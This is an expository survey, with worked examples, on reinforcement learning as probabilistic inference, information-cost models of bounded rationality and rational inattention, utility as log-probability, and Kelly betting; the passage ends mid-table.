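Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, removes the optimality variable. He gives each deterministic policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return, so he averages over luck before taking the exponential. This agrees with maximum entropy for a single choice at τ = 1, but differs when the agent can return to a state. In one of his examples, one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, while the other gives no reward and returns the agent to the same state with probability ρ. His posterior gives the unrewarded action a probability of 0.269 for every ρ. As in the stay-or-exit example, a maximum-entropy agent is rewarded for entropy on every visit, and at ρ = 0.9 it takes the unrewarded action with probability 0.778.

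### What inference makes possible

The best argument for control as inference is practical, since any algorithm that can compute or approximate a posterior becomes a candidate for planning. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues adapt belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm, to problems whose state has too many variables for every state to be listed. Tolpin uses sequential Monte Carlo, which keeps a population of weighted samples. Kim and colleagues train their flow policy with a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for models with hidden variables. The inference can also run in reverse. Given demonstrations assumed to be successful, a program can search for the reward function that makes them most probable.

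If two goals have separate success variables, the probability of achieving both at a step is exp((r₁+r₂)/τ), so requiring both means adding the rewards. For a single choice with a uniform reference, the combined policy is the normalised product of the two separate policies. Over many steps, adding the two Q-functions is only an approximation, because each is computed for an agent that later pursues one goal alone. Levine cites a result that bounds the error. In Todorov's problems, the equation for z is linear, so adding the solutions for two final goals gives the exact solution to the problem in which the agent may finish at either.

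This view also covers partial observability, because inference already handles hidden variables. Imohiosen, Watson and Peters (2020), in *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, treat a quadratic cost as the log-likelihood of a noisy measurement. They give the algorithm real measurements for the past and use desired values in place of future measurements. In their example with a linear system, a single algorithm estimates the state for 50 steps, then starts controlling it, and recovers the standard optimal controller.

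Hidden variables also bring the optimism back. Suppose a closed box holds a prize of 3 with probability 10%, and the alternative is a sure reward of 1. Exact conditioning makes the agent 69% confident of the prize before it has opened the box. Holding its beliefs fixed lowers the box's value to 0.3. But if the choice recurs on 100 days, with the same contents each day, always taking the sure reward earns 100, while opening the box once and then choosing the better option earns 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 99 = 119.1 on average. An agent that values the box at 0.3 each day overlooks this gain, because the 0.3 excludes the value of learning what the box contains.

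### Uncertainty about the environment

The central objection in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) is that the standard form of control as inference replaces a reinforcement learner's uncertainty about its environment with average rewards. The resulting "posterior" over actions then has no close relation to the probability, given the data, that an action is the best one.

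Their example has N actions. The first gives a reward of 1, the second gives either 2 or −2 in every episode, and the rest give slightly less than 1. Only the second action's reward is unknown, and it is equally likely to be 2 or −2. The best plan is to try the second action once and then stay with whichever of the first two is better. Regret is the reward lost compared with an agent that knew the second action's reward from the start. Under this plan, it is 3 if that reward is −2 and 0 if it is 2, so the average regret is 1.5.

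Thompson sampling draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs in each episode and acts optimally for it. Its average regret is 2. Soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm based on the soft Bellman equations, works from average rewards, which are 0 for the second action and about 1 for all the others. With 100 actions and a temperature τ of 0.1, it tries the second action about once in two million episodes. Raising the temperature makes it try that action more often, but even with completely random choices, the average wait, and so the regret, grows in proportion to the number of actions, N.

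O'Donoghue and colleagues fix the framework with their K-learning algorithm. It treats each action's optimal value as a random variable under the agent's beliefs, puts that value inside the exponential, and averages over those beliefs. The second action's score becomes τ log E[exp(r/τ)], the same expression that overvalued the gamble. With 100 actions and τ = 0.1, an agent using this score tries the second action 99% of the time. The score's optimism leads to bad bets when an action's reward is random each time, but when the reward is fixed and unknown, it leads the agent to try the action and learn the reward.

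Computing the exact score is hard in larger problems, so K-learning uses an upper bound on it. The algorithm adds a bonus to each reward, which shrinks as the agent tries the action more often, and sets the temperature by a schedule. Its average regret in the example is at most 2.2. O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested it on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must move right at every step to reach the only large reward, with a small penalty for each such move. K-learning and Thompson sampling worked on large grids, both with tables of values and with small neural networks, while soft Q-learning did not. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms from the standard framework do very well where exploration is easy, and they attribute the framework's popularity to this.

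A defender could reply that Levine's model is about planning when the agent already has a model of the environment, and that uncertainty can be included in the state. If the state includes the agent's beliefs, opening the box changes the state, and the later rewards reflect what the agent learned. This answers the objection in principle, but the number of possible future beliefs grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so the framework loses the computational convenience that made it attractive.

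Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, keep the idea of inferring optimality but define the event as the unknown optimal policy visiting a given state and taking a given action. They illustrate it with a chain of states whose last reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each move right gives a tiny negative reward, and the agent can leave at any point. Depending on the last reward, the optimal policy either leaves at once or goes all the way, so it never leaves partway. Soft Q-learning nevertheless leaves with probability one half at each state, and with 20 moves it needs about a million episodes to reach the end. An agent that samples from the proper posterior needs two on average, because once it has moved right it keeps going. The proper posterior is intractable in general, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate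 it with an algorithm called VAPOR, which sets a separate degree of optimism and entropy regularisation for each state and action. VAPOR reaches the end of the chain in the first episode.

### What the definition explains

The choice of an exponential can be justified. Suppose that steps succeed independently, that the chance of overall success depends only on total reward, and that a reward of zero means certain success. Then the success probability f must satisfy f(r₁)·f(r₂) = f(r₁ + r₂), and the only continuous functions that do so are exponentials. With success probability defined this way, Bayes' rule explains the form of a soft policy and why its value is a log-probability.

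The definition does not explain what O is. For most tasks there is no test that a step with a reward of −0.5 would pass 61% of the time. In a task of fixed length, subtracting another 10 from every reward makes success at each step about 22,000 times less likely at τ = 1 but leaves the policy unchanged. The probability of success therefore carries no information about the task. Levine observes that deleting O and using exp(r/τ) as an unnormalised weight on each step gives the same results. Imohiosen and colleagues likewise describe the variable as a way to turn any cost function into a log-likelihood. This construction does not supply the rewards or the temperature. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) instead does without rewards and defines optimal behaviour as the posterior distribution itself, so a designer who follows it has to supply the probabilities directly.

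Sometimes success is a real event, such as a robot grasping a cup. Suppose one grip works half the time in any light. Another works 90% of the time in good light and 20% in bad light, and the robot must choose a grip before it knows what the light will be. If good and bad light are equally likely, the second grip works 55% of the time and is the better choice. Exact conditioning ranks the grips correctly because it scores them by their overall probability of success. The repaired objective averages log-probabilities, which gives −0.857 for the second grip and −0.693 for the first, so it ranks the worse grip higher.

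The same reasoning applies to the gamble. After a shift of 3, the sure reward succeeds with probability 0.135 and the gamble with probability 0.145, so gambling is the right choice if the goal is to succeed. It is a mistake only if the goal is a high average reward. Holding the dynamics fixed therefore treats reward as the goal and success as a device for computing a policy.

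## The view that utility is the goal and information has a price

Someone with savings to invest can read about two or three funds or spend months comparing hundreds. A longer search tends to find a better fund, but the money earns nothing in the meantime. Classical decision theory leaves out this cost. In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people settle for an option that is good enough because they cannot search forever. Economists and psychologists call this bounded rationality.

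Ortega and Braun model this with the objective from the Gibbs identity. Utility keeps its classical meaning, and τ is the amount of utility the objective subtracts for each nat by which the agent's choices diverge from its default.

On this view, the agent does not value randomness. In Todorov's control problems, choices are random because the uncontrolled system is random. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) instead attributes the randomness to the agent's limited capacity, so a bounded agent can act randomly even in a deterministic world.

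### Gas in a box

The argument for a price starts from physics. An agent that processes information must change the state of some physical system, such as a brain or a chip, and such changes can require work. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, use the example of a single gas molecule that moves freely in a box of volume V. A piston then confines it to a part of the box with volume pV. The molecule was in that part with probability p and is now there for certain, which fixes −log p nats of information. The work follows in three steps:

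1. At temperature T, a molecule in volume v presses on the piston with pressure kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant.
2. Adding up this pressure over the change in volume from V to pV gives kT·log(V/pV) = −kT·log p.
3. Each nat therefore costs kT of work, which at room temperature is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

To cover changes from one distribution to another, Ortega and Braun define the free utility of a distribution p. It corresponds to free energy in physics, with utility in place of negative energy:

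J(p; U) = E_p[U] + τ·H(p)

1. Suppose the default p0 maximises free utility under some initial utility U0. By the Gibbs identity, U0 = τ log p0 + c for some constant c, and the maximum is c.
2. A new task adds a utility u. The free utility of p is now E_p[u] + E_p[U0] + τ·H(p), which equals E_p[u] − τ·KL(p‖p0) + c.
3. Subtracting the initial value c leaves E_p[u] − τ·KL(p‖p0).

The free-utility difference is thus the objective in the Gibbs identity. Ortega and Braun equate it with the work needed to change the state of a physical system at constant temperature. The first step treats the default as if it already expressed a utility. They justify this with a separate theorem that utility is log-probability.

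### From physical work to deliberation

The physical argument gives only weak support for a penalty on real deliberation. The work of kT per nat is a minimum, and the piston reaches it only if it moves slowly enough for the temperature to stay constant. This minimum is also too small to be what stops people from thinking longer, since one joule, roughly the work of lifting an apple by a metre, would be enough for 2.4 × 10²⁰ nats.

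Ortega and Braun allow for larger costs by giving each device its own conversion factor. They say we can treat a coin, a door or a train as if it were a molecule in a box, but with a higher price per nat. However, the cost of opening a door also depends differently on probability. Suppose the door is already open with probability p. It needs no push if it is open and one push if it is closed, so the average effort of making sure it is open is proportional to 1 − p and never exceeds one push, whereas −log p grows without limit as p falls.

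KL divergence also does not depend on how the agent gets from one distribution to the other. For a lock with 1,000 equally likely combinations, going from a uniform distribution to certainty about the right one is a change of log 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats, whether the agent reads the combination on the door or tries them one by one. Ortega and Braun leave for future work the question of how their KL term relates to the time and memory that algorithms need. Gottwald and Braun later described free energies in models of behaviour as only vaguely inspired by free energy in physics.

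Random search provides a better link to deliberation. Suppose an agent draws m options from its default distribution and keeps the best. Each further draw helps less. In one of Ortega and Braun's examples, the options are worth between 1 and 10, each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, and the agent does best to stop after about 35 draws. They interpret 1/τ as the number of draws and prove that the difference between the sampler's choice probabilities and the Gibbs distribution shrinks exponentially as this number grows. The proof relies on both distributions concentrating on the best option, so it gives little information about small numbers of draws.

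In the three-option example, though, the match is good even for two draws. Choosing the better of two draws gives an expected utility of 1.444 at a divergence of 0.162 nats from the default. The highest expected utility possible at that divergence is 1.455.

Random search also answers an old objection to bounded rationality, that an agent that must weigh the effort of thinking faces a harder problem than the one it already could not solve. The sampler never weighs this effort, because it simply draws samples until its time runs out. An observer uses the formula to describe its choices.

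But the time this kind of search takes grows roughly exponentially with the divergence from the default, while the formula's penalty grows linearly. If no two options tie, choosing the best of m draws gives a divergence of log m − (m − 1)/m, so ten draws give 1.40 nats and a hundred give 3.62.

### Rational inattention

Economists reached a similar formula by asking how much people should find out before they act. In 2003, Christopher Sims proposed mutual information as a measure of the cost of attention. In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay connected the resulting choices to the logit model, a standard economic model of random choice. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) describes both contributions and tests the theory.

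Let the world be in state w with probability ρ(w), and let the agent choose action a with probability p(a|w). Write p̄(a) for the overall probability of the action, averaged over states. For any default q(a), the expected KL cost has two parts:

Σ ρ(w)·KL(p(·|w)‖q) = I(W;A) + KL(p̄‖q)

This follows from splitting log(p(a|w)/q(a)) into log(p(a|w)/p̄(a)) + log(p̄(a)/q(a)) and averaging. The first part, I(W;A), is the mutual information between state and action, which measures how much the action reveals about the state. The second part is zero when q = p̄. An agent that can choose its default will therefore set it to its own average behaviour, and then it pays only for mutual information. Its best policy is

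p(a|w) ∝ p̄(a)·exp(u(a,w)/τ)

Since p̄ depends on the policy and the policy on p̄, an algorithm can find both by computing each from the other in turn.

Suppose there are two equally likely states, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, the best default is to choose each action with probability 1/2. At τ = 1, the agent matches the state with probability e/(1 + e) = 0.731.

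| Strategy | expected payoff | information used (nats) | net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the state | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Optimal attention | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| Learn the state exactly | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

Letting the agent choose its default changes the theory in two ways. First, the agent is penalised only for responding to the state. The three-option example has a single state, so an agent that could choose its default would always take the best option and incur no penalty. Second, the agent may never choose some actions, which cannot happen with a fixed default that gives every action some probability. If the first state has probability 0.6, the agent chooses the first action 72% of the time and is still right with probability 0.731. Once the first state's probability exceeds 0.731, the agent always chooses the first action, because attending to the state is no longer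 worthwhile.

### People under time pressure

Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the version with a default in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*. Thirty people solved logic puzzles disguised as patterns of black and white circles. Each puzzle had eight possible answers, one of them correct. Subjects trained with 10 seconds per puzzle, then had 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, without knowing in advance which.

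Ortega and Stocker fitted a utility for each answer to each puzzle and a value of 1/τ for each time limit. They took the default from each person's overall choice frequencies. The average KL divergence between the observed and fitted choices was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a model without a default (one bit is 0.693 nats). With less time, people fell back on the answers they gave most often.

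The utilities and the default came from the same choices the model had to explain, so the good fit is not strong evidence for KL as the penalty. The fit mainly shows that a single number per time limit describes how far people move from their habits. This number grew roughly with the logarithm of the time allowed. It should have doubled whenever the time doubled if 1/τ counted draws and people drew at a steady rate. Subjects also failed to learn the answer to a fifth puzzle that appeared only in the test, although it was the most common training puzzle with its colours inverted. They had probably learned to recognise the training puzzles, which is easier than solving a new one.

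Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, used a task whose payoffs they set themselves. Ten participants moved a robotic handle towards one of four overlapping targets. Participants had to start within either 300 milliseconds or a shorter limit set for each person, and then had 300 milliseconds to complete the movement. Reaction times averaged 202 milliseconds with the longer limit and 154 with the shorter one. The mutual information between target and endpoint was 1.56 bits with the longer limit and 1.42 with the shorter one, a difference of about 3 bits per second of extra reaction time. Participants also hit the target less often with the shorter limit.

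Schach and colleagues then calculated the highest hit rate anyone could achieve with the same amount of information, given the imprecision of each person's movements. On average, subjects achieved more than 92% of the possible improvement over acting without information. When one target was more likely than the others, they used only 1.01 to 1.09 bits and hit the target about as often as before. An agent with a well-chosen default would do the same, but Schach and colleagues point out that the amount of information would fall similarly if people did not adapt at all. The high efficiency shows that people made good use of the information they had, but not how much utility they would give up to process one bit less.

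*Bounded rational decision-making models suggest capacity-limited concurrent motor planning* uses the same kind of trade-off to model how the brain prepares several possible movements at once. *An Information-Theoretic Account of Semantic Interference in Word Production* uses it to model why people name things more slowly when related words compete.

### Tests of the Shannon cost

An experimenter can learn what information costs by varying the reward and seeing how much harder people try. Dean and Neligh showed people 100 red and blue balls and paid them according to how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time. In the first two experiments, people earned points that raised their chance of winning a cash prize, so their expected utility was linear in points whatever their attitude to financial risk.

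In the first experiment, 28 people saw either 49 or 51 red balls on a screen. They could choose a safe option that always paid 50 points, or a second option that paid slightly more than 50 with 51 red balls but less with 49. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. When there were 51 red balls, people chose the second option 28.3% of the time without the third option and 55.6% of the time with it. The third option had made it worth finding out how many red balls there were, and people who looked more carefully could see when the second option was best.

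Models with fixed attention cannot explain this increase. A KL penalty with a fixed default cannot explain it either, because it keeps the odds between the first two options constant in each state, so adding a third option can only make both less likely. The result supports the economists' version, in which the default adapts to the task.

The second experiment is the matching example with different rewards. Its 52 subjects earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points for correctly judging whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. If information costs τ times the mutual information, which is what economists call the Shannon cost, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the reward divided by τ. The accuracy rate at one reward therefore determines τ, which then predicts the rates at the other three.

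| Reward (points) | correct answers | implied price of a nat (points) | prediction from the 40-point result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.0% | 7 | 53% |
| 40 | 71.0% | 45 | 71% |
| 70 | 72.5% | 72 | 83% |
| 95 | 75.0% | 86 | 89% |

People responded to rewards, but much less than the Shannon cost predicts. Averaging over people with different costs could produce part of this pattern, so Dean and Neligh also compared pairs of reward levels within individuals. In 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than predicted 66 times and significantly more quickly 8 times. Yet 81% of subjects showed no significant violation of the conditions that any theory of costly attention must satisfy, so some cost function can explain most people's choices. *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy* also reports a weaker response to incentives than the model implies.

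The third experiment varied how likely each state was. The Shannon cost predicts that people stop paying attention once one state is likely enough, as in the matching example. Of the people predicted to stop, based on their choices when the states were equally likely, only about 30% always chose the likelier answer, compared with between 0% and 13% of those predicted to keep paying attention. The prediction was therefore right about the direction of the effect but wrong for most of the people predicted to stop.

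In the fourth experiment, 23 people judged whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50. Their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points for each ball further from 50. Mutual information does not depend on how similar two states look, so a model based on it predicts as many mistakes with 51 red balls as with 60.

Dean and Neligh fitted other costs to the second and fourth experiments together and compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The Shannon cost scored 1,689. Making similar states harder to distinguish barely changed the score, to 1,690, but also raising the cost to a power lowered it to 670. Replacing Shannon entropy with a more general formula, instead of using a power, gave 647. The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), likewise rejects costs that are linear in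 Shannon entropy and favours a more general cost.

These fits assume that people know what attention costs them and choose the best amount. *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) tested this by offering people aids that made attention easier. Demand for the aids rose with the reward for accuracy, but by less than it would have if people judged their costs correctly. People may therefore respond weakly to rewards partly because they misjudge these costs, in which case the fitted cost function would mix the true cost with their mistakes about it.

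### Why KL divergence?

The main objection to this view is that the cost of thinking need not be a KL divergence. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin showed that the mathematics of regularised reinforcement learning works with any strongly convex penalty. Dewan and Neligh (2019), in *Estimating Information Cost Functions in Models of Rational Inattention*, found mixed evidence even for the weaker assumptions that costs are convex and continuous.

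One reply is Ortega and Braun's axiomatic argument. They assume that the cost of making an event certain depends only on its probability, that less probable events cost more, and that costs add up when the agent narrows the possibilities in stages. If f(p) is the cost for an event of probability p, the last assumption means f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Only f(p) = −τ log p, with τ > 0, satisfies all three assumptions.

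The experiments give reasons to doubt two of them. One is that cost depends only on probability, which would mean that it does not matter how similar 50 and 51 red balls look. The other is that costs add up, so that twice as much information costs twice as much. In the version of Dean and Neligh's model that raises mutual information to a power, the best-fitting exponent for the second experiment alone was 4.23, so doubling the information multiplies the cost by about 19.

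Coding theory offers another reply. An efficient code gives shorter codewords to more common messages, with a length of about −log p for a message of probability p. If an agent encodes its actions with a code designed for p0 but draws them from p, the average message is KL(p‖p0) longer than necessary. Mutual information has a similar meaning. Schach and colleagues note that choosing with limited information is equivalent to the problem in rate–distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits a channel must carry, using any code, to keep errors at an acceptable level. That minimum is a mutual information.

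This argument justifies the formula when communication is the bottleneck, for example between the part of a system that sees the state and the part that acts. But in general, a code reaches the limit only by encoding many states together. The optimal agent in the matching example uses 0.16 bits per choice, and a code cannot send 0.16 bits for a single decision that can't wait to be encoded with others. The limit also does not account for the computation needed to encode and decode.

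Gottwald and Braun give an argument that does not assume a penalty on information. Suppose an observer knows only the average utility that an agent achieves. If many independent draws from p0 happen to have this average, their frequencies will almost certainly be close to the distribution that has the smallest KL divergence from p0 among those with the same average, which is a Gibbs distribution. This makes the formula a good guess about an agent when little else is known, but it gives the agent itself no reason to penalise divergence.

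Schach and colleagues claim only that an agent that uses more time or effort sensibly will process more information, so the price of a nat may vary. If the total cost is any smooth, increasing and convex function g of the divergence, the best policy is still a Gibbs distribution, with a temperature equal to the slope of g at the amount of information the agent uses. This would explain why the implied price rose from 7 to 86 points in Dean and Neligh's second experiment. However, a temperature measured at one reward no longer predicts behaviour at another, and a varying price does not explain why similar states are harder to tell apart.

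## The view that utility is itself a log-probability

Ortega and Braun's derivation of a penalty for information treats an agent's default behaviour as if it already expressed a utility. This step rests on a bolder claim in their paper *A conversion between utility and information*. An observer who knows nothing about a system's goals can still see that some histories are more probable than others, and Ortega and Braun propose treating the more probable histories as more desirable. This assumption and two further requirements fix the reward of every event up to a choice of unit.

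### Three requirements and a logarithm

- Real-valued: every event with positive probability has a reward, which is a real number.
- Additive: the reward of x and y together is the reward of x plus the reward of y given x.
- Order-preserving: one event has a higher reward than another exactly when it is more probable.

Ortega and Braun illustrate additivity with the example of a breakfast. The reward of coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant for someone who already has the coffee. Two coffees need not be worth twice as much as one, because the reward of the second depends on already having the first.

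The proof that reward must be a logarithm resembles Claude Shannon's argument for the form of entropy:

1. Equally probable events have equal rewards, so reward is some increasing function f of probability.
2. The probability of x and y is P(x)·P(y|x), so additivity means f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). Setting p = q = 1 gives f(1) = 0, and f is therefore negative below 1.
3. Repeating step 2 gives f(pⁿ) = n·f(p).
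4. Take any p and q strictly between 0 and 1, and any n. Some whole number m satisfies qᵐ⁺¹ < pⁿ ≤ qᵐ. Applying f and dividing by n·f(q), which is negative, gives m/n ≤ f(p)/f(q) < (m+1)/n.
5. The logarithm is also increasing and also turns products into sums, so log p/log q lies in the same interval. The interval has width 1/n, and n can be as large as we like, so the two ratios are equal. Holding q fixed, f(p) = k log p for some k > 0.

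For example, when p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the bounds on the ratio are 1.7 and 1.8 for n = 10, and 1.736 and 1.737 for n = 1,000.

The proof needs events of every probability. In the earlier weather example, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the three requirements allow f(3/4) any value between zero and half of f(1/2). Ortega and Braun (2010), in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence*, remove this freedom by requiring one function f to work for all probability spaces. They also allow an added constant, so that utility is k log P + b.

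The result depends mainly on the order-preserving requirement, because rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning are real-valued and additive without any link to probability. The proof shows that the assumed link must be logarithmic, but it gives no separate reason to believe in the link. The obvious difficulty is that likely events can be unwelcome. Ortega and Braun replied in 2009 that the environment also has preferred histories and competes with the agent to bring them about. In 2011, they applied the requirements to a decision-maker who can freely choose the probabilities, and reversed the ordering for an opponent.

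### Reward as negative surprisal

With k = 1, the reward of an event is minus its surprisal, so it is never positive. The total reward usually falls without limit as a sequence grows, so Ortega and Braun define the utility of a sequence as its average reward per step. The expected utility is minus the entropy per step, which is −0.693 for a fair coin, −0.325 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and zero for a coin that always lands heads. Each coin's probabilities define a different reward function, so these numbers do not rank the coins by any one agent's preferences.

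The biased coin also shows that a system with these rewards does not generally maximise them. A coin that always landed heads would earn log 0.9 = −0.105 per toss, while the biased coin earns an average of −0.325. The biased coin's behaviour instead maximises free utility, which is expected reward plus entropy. Its free utility is −0.325 + 0.325 = 0, compared with −0.105 for always landing heads. Ortega and Braun prove this in general in their 2010 paper. Inferring utilities from probabilities therefore assumes an agent that maximises expected utility plus entropy. An agent that maximised expected utility alone and had a single best option would always choose it, so its choice probabilities would show only which option was best.

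### The loss from misprediction

An agent's distribution covers its observations as well as its actions. Suppose observations come from q while the agent predicts p. Its average reward for them is

E_q[log p] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

The agent loses utility equal to the entropy of the observations, plus a KL term for predicting them badly, plus the entropy of its own actions. It cannot avoid the first loss if its actions do not affect the observations.

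Ortega and Braun illustrate this with an agent that watches the biased coin and guesses each toss. After n heads in t tosses, it predicts heads with probability (n + 1)/(t + 2) and guesses whichever side it considers more likely. Its guesses are deterministic, so its actions have no entropy. If heads come up exactly 90% of the time, its expected reward develops as follows:

| Tosses seen | predicted chance of heads | KL loss | expected reward for next toss |
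|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.368 | −0.693 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.018 | −0.343 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 0.0003 | −0.325 |

Learning removes the KL loss and leaves the entropy of the coin. But the reward does not depend on whether the guesses are right, so an agent that made the same predictions and guessed tails every time would earn just as much.

The same thing happens in Ortega and Braun's other example, matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Both players learn to choose at random. Each combination then has probability 1/4, so a player's reward is log(1/4) = −1.386 whether it wins or loses. To make winning matter, a designer has to give winning outcomes a higher probability in the agent's distribution. Ortega and Braun suggest exponentiating any scale of desirability and normalising the result. In the three-option example, this turns the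 utilities 0, 1 and 2 into rewards of −2.408, −1.408 and −0.408.

### Utility as description length

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same recipe to describe optimisation as compression. In an efficient code for a distribution q that makes houses likely, worlds with a house have short descriptions and worlds with a pile of timber have long ones, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

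With finitely many outcomes and q ∝ exp(u), maximising expected utility is the same as minimising cross-entropy, as in the rewriting by Rosas and colleagues. Here the cross-entropy is the average description length. If the agent's actions lead to outcomes with distribution p, this length is the unpredictability of the outcome plus its divergence from the desired distribution:

E_p[−log q] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

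Alex Mennen pointed out in the comments that q does not refer to the agent's beliefs. This is a weaker claim than Ortega and Braun's, because q encodes already specified preferences and need not describe how anything behaves.

Readers disagreed about whether describing utility this way adds anything. The commenter localdeity imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ states and a person who dislikes a random quarter of them. Restricting the world to the states this person likes shortens its description only from 100 bits to 99.58, however strongly the person dislikes the others. johnswentworth replied that this is informative, because such a person is easy to satisfy, and that compression, unlike utility, gives changes a meaningful size.

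localdeity then described a rack with ten rows of ten holes and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row narrows down the possibilities exactly as much as filling the bottom row, but it takes more work. For johnswentworth, the extra work matters because the energy could have improved some other part of the world, which the description should include. localdeity objected that energy, once spent, usually becomes waste heat, which has more possible states than a charged battery.

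The claim about size is also doubtful because the post allows q ∝ exp(αu) for any α > 0, which makes the difference in length between a good and a bad outcome as arbitrary as the unit of utility. Daniel Kokotajlo asked how a length that cannot fall below zero could represent a utility with no maximum, such as the number of paperclips. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone optimises it.

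Since the two objectives are equivalent, rewriting one as the other predicts no new behaviour. It would be useful only if it made some theorems easier to prove in terms of information. Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for one such result, a proof that systems which steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contain a model of the world and a search process.

### Minimising surprisal and minimising divergence

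An anonymous reader noticed that the two parts of the description length do not balance each other. An agent that can bring about any distribution will put all its probability on the best outcome, where the entropy is zero. The three-option example confirms this:

| Policy | expected utility | entropy | KL(p‖q) | expected surprisal under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the best option | 2.000 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.408 |
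| Match q | 1.575 | 0.832 | 0 | 0.832 |
| Choose uniformly | 1.000 | 1.099 | 0.309 | 1.408 |

Minimising expected surprisal is therefore classical utility maximisation, while minimising KL divergence is the maximum-entropy objective with τ = 1. Choosing uniformly gives a lower KL divergence than always taking the best option.

Minimising cross-entropy is easy to confuse with minimising KL divergence because the two are usually equivalent in machine learning. Leon Lang, reviewing the post, observed that training a model usually means holding the data distribution p fixed and moving the model q towards it. The entropy of p is then constant, so both objectives give the same model. An agent instead holds q fixed and changes p, which also changes the entropy.

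*Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) calls the two goals the evidence objective and the divergence objective. In a simulation, the researchers gave an agent a desired distribution with two peaks. The agent's predicted outcomes were concentrated tightly around the higher peak under the evidence objective, but matched both peaks almost exactly under the divergence objective.

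Millidge and colleagues suggest that minimising divergence could explain probability matching. When one option wins 90% of the time and another 10%, people often choose the second about 10% of the time. They then win 82% of the time, although always choosing the first would win 90%. An agent that minimises divergence does the same if its desired distribution over the options is 90 to 10. But that distribution does not follow from the chances of winning alone. If the utilities are those chances, 0.9 and 0.1, the agent chooses the better option only 69% of the time at τ = 1, and 90% of the time at τ = 0.364. The explanation also needs a reason why people would want to match these frequencies.

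The two objectives agree if every policy leads to the same entropy, because then only the KL term can vary. johnswentworth shows how to arrange this by adding variables to the description of the world. In the three-option example, suppose a random device always draws an option from q and records the result, whether the agent copies it or ignores it and takes the best option. The desired distribution does not favour any of the device's results, so it gives each one probability 1/3. The total entropy is then 0.832 under both policies, and the divergence is 0.674 for ignoring the device and 1.099 for copying it.

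The ranking has reversed, although the options and their utilities are the same. An agent that minimises divergence may therefore take the best option or randomise, depending on which variables the description includes. For an agent that minimises surprisal, the recorded result adds log 3 to every policy's score, so the ranking of policies does not change.

### Kelly betting

Gambling gives information an exact value in utility without assuming that probable events are desirable. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considers a gambler who receives the results of games over a noisy private wire before other people know them. The teams are evenly matched, so the gambler can bet at even money. Suppose the wire is right 90% of the time and the gambler stakes a fraction ℓ of their capital on each game. The capital's logarithm then grows on average by

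G = 0.9·log(1 + ℓ) + 0.1·log(1 − ℓ)

The growth rate is greatest at ℓ = 0.8, where each win multiplies the capital by 1.8 and each loss by 0.2. The capital then grows by 0.368 nats (0.531 bits) per bet, a typical factor of 1.445. This rate equals the mutual information between the wire's message and the result, so each bit of information corresponds to one doubling of the capital.

If the gambler staked everything, expected capital would grow by a factor of 1.8 per bet instead of 1.64. But the gambler's chance of still having any money after 100 bets would be about 1 in 38,000.

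The formula for general odds shows the value of good predictions. Let the bookmaker pay 1/r(s) for each unit staked on outcome s, with the numbers r(s) adding up to one, and let the gambler divide all their capital in shares b(s). If the true probabilities are q(s), growth is

E_q[log(b/r)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖b)

The best shares are the true probabilities, whatever the odds. Qian (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, describes the two terms as the available potential and the loss from a wrong model, and credits the core result to Kelly. For the even-money bets, where staking 80% has the same effect as dividing the capital 90 to 10, the loss depends on the gambler's beliefs as follows:

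| Believed chance of winning | stake | growth per bet (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.252 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.224 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9998 | −0.228 |

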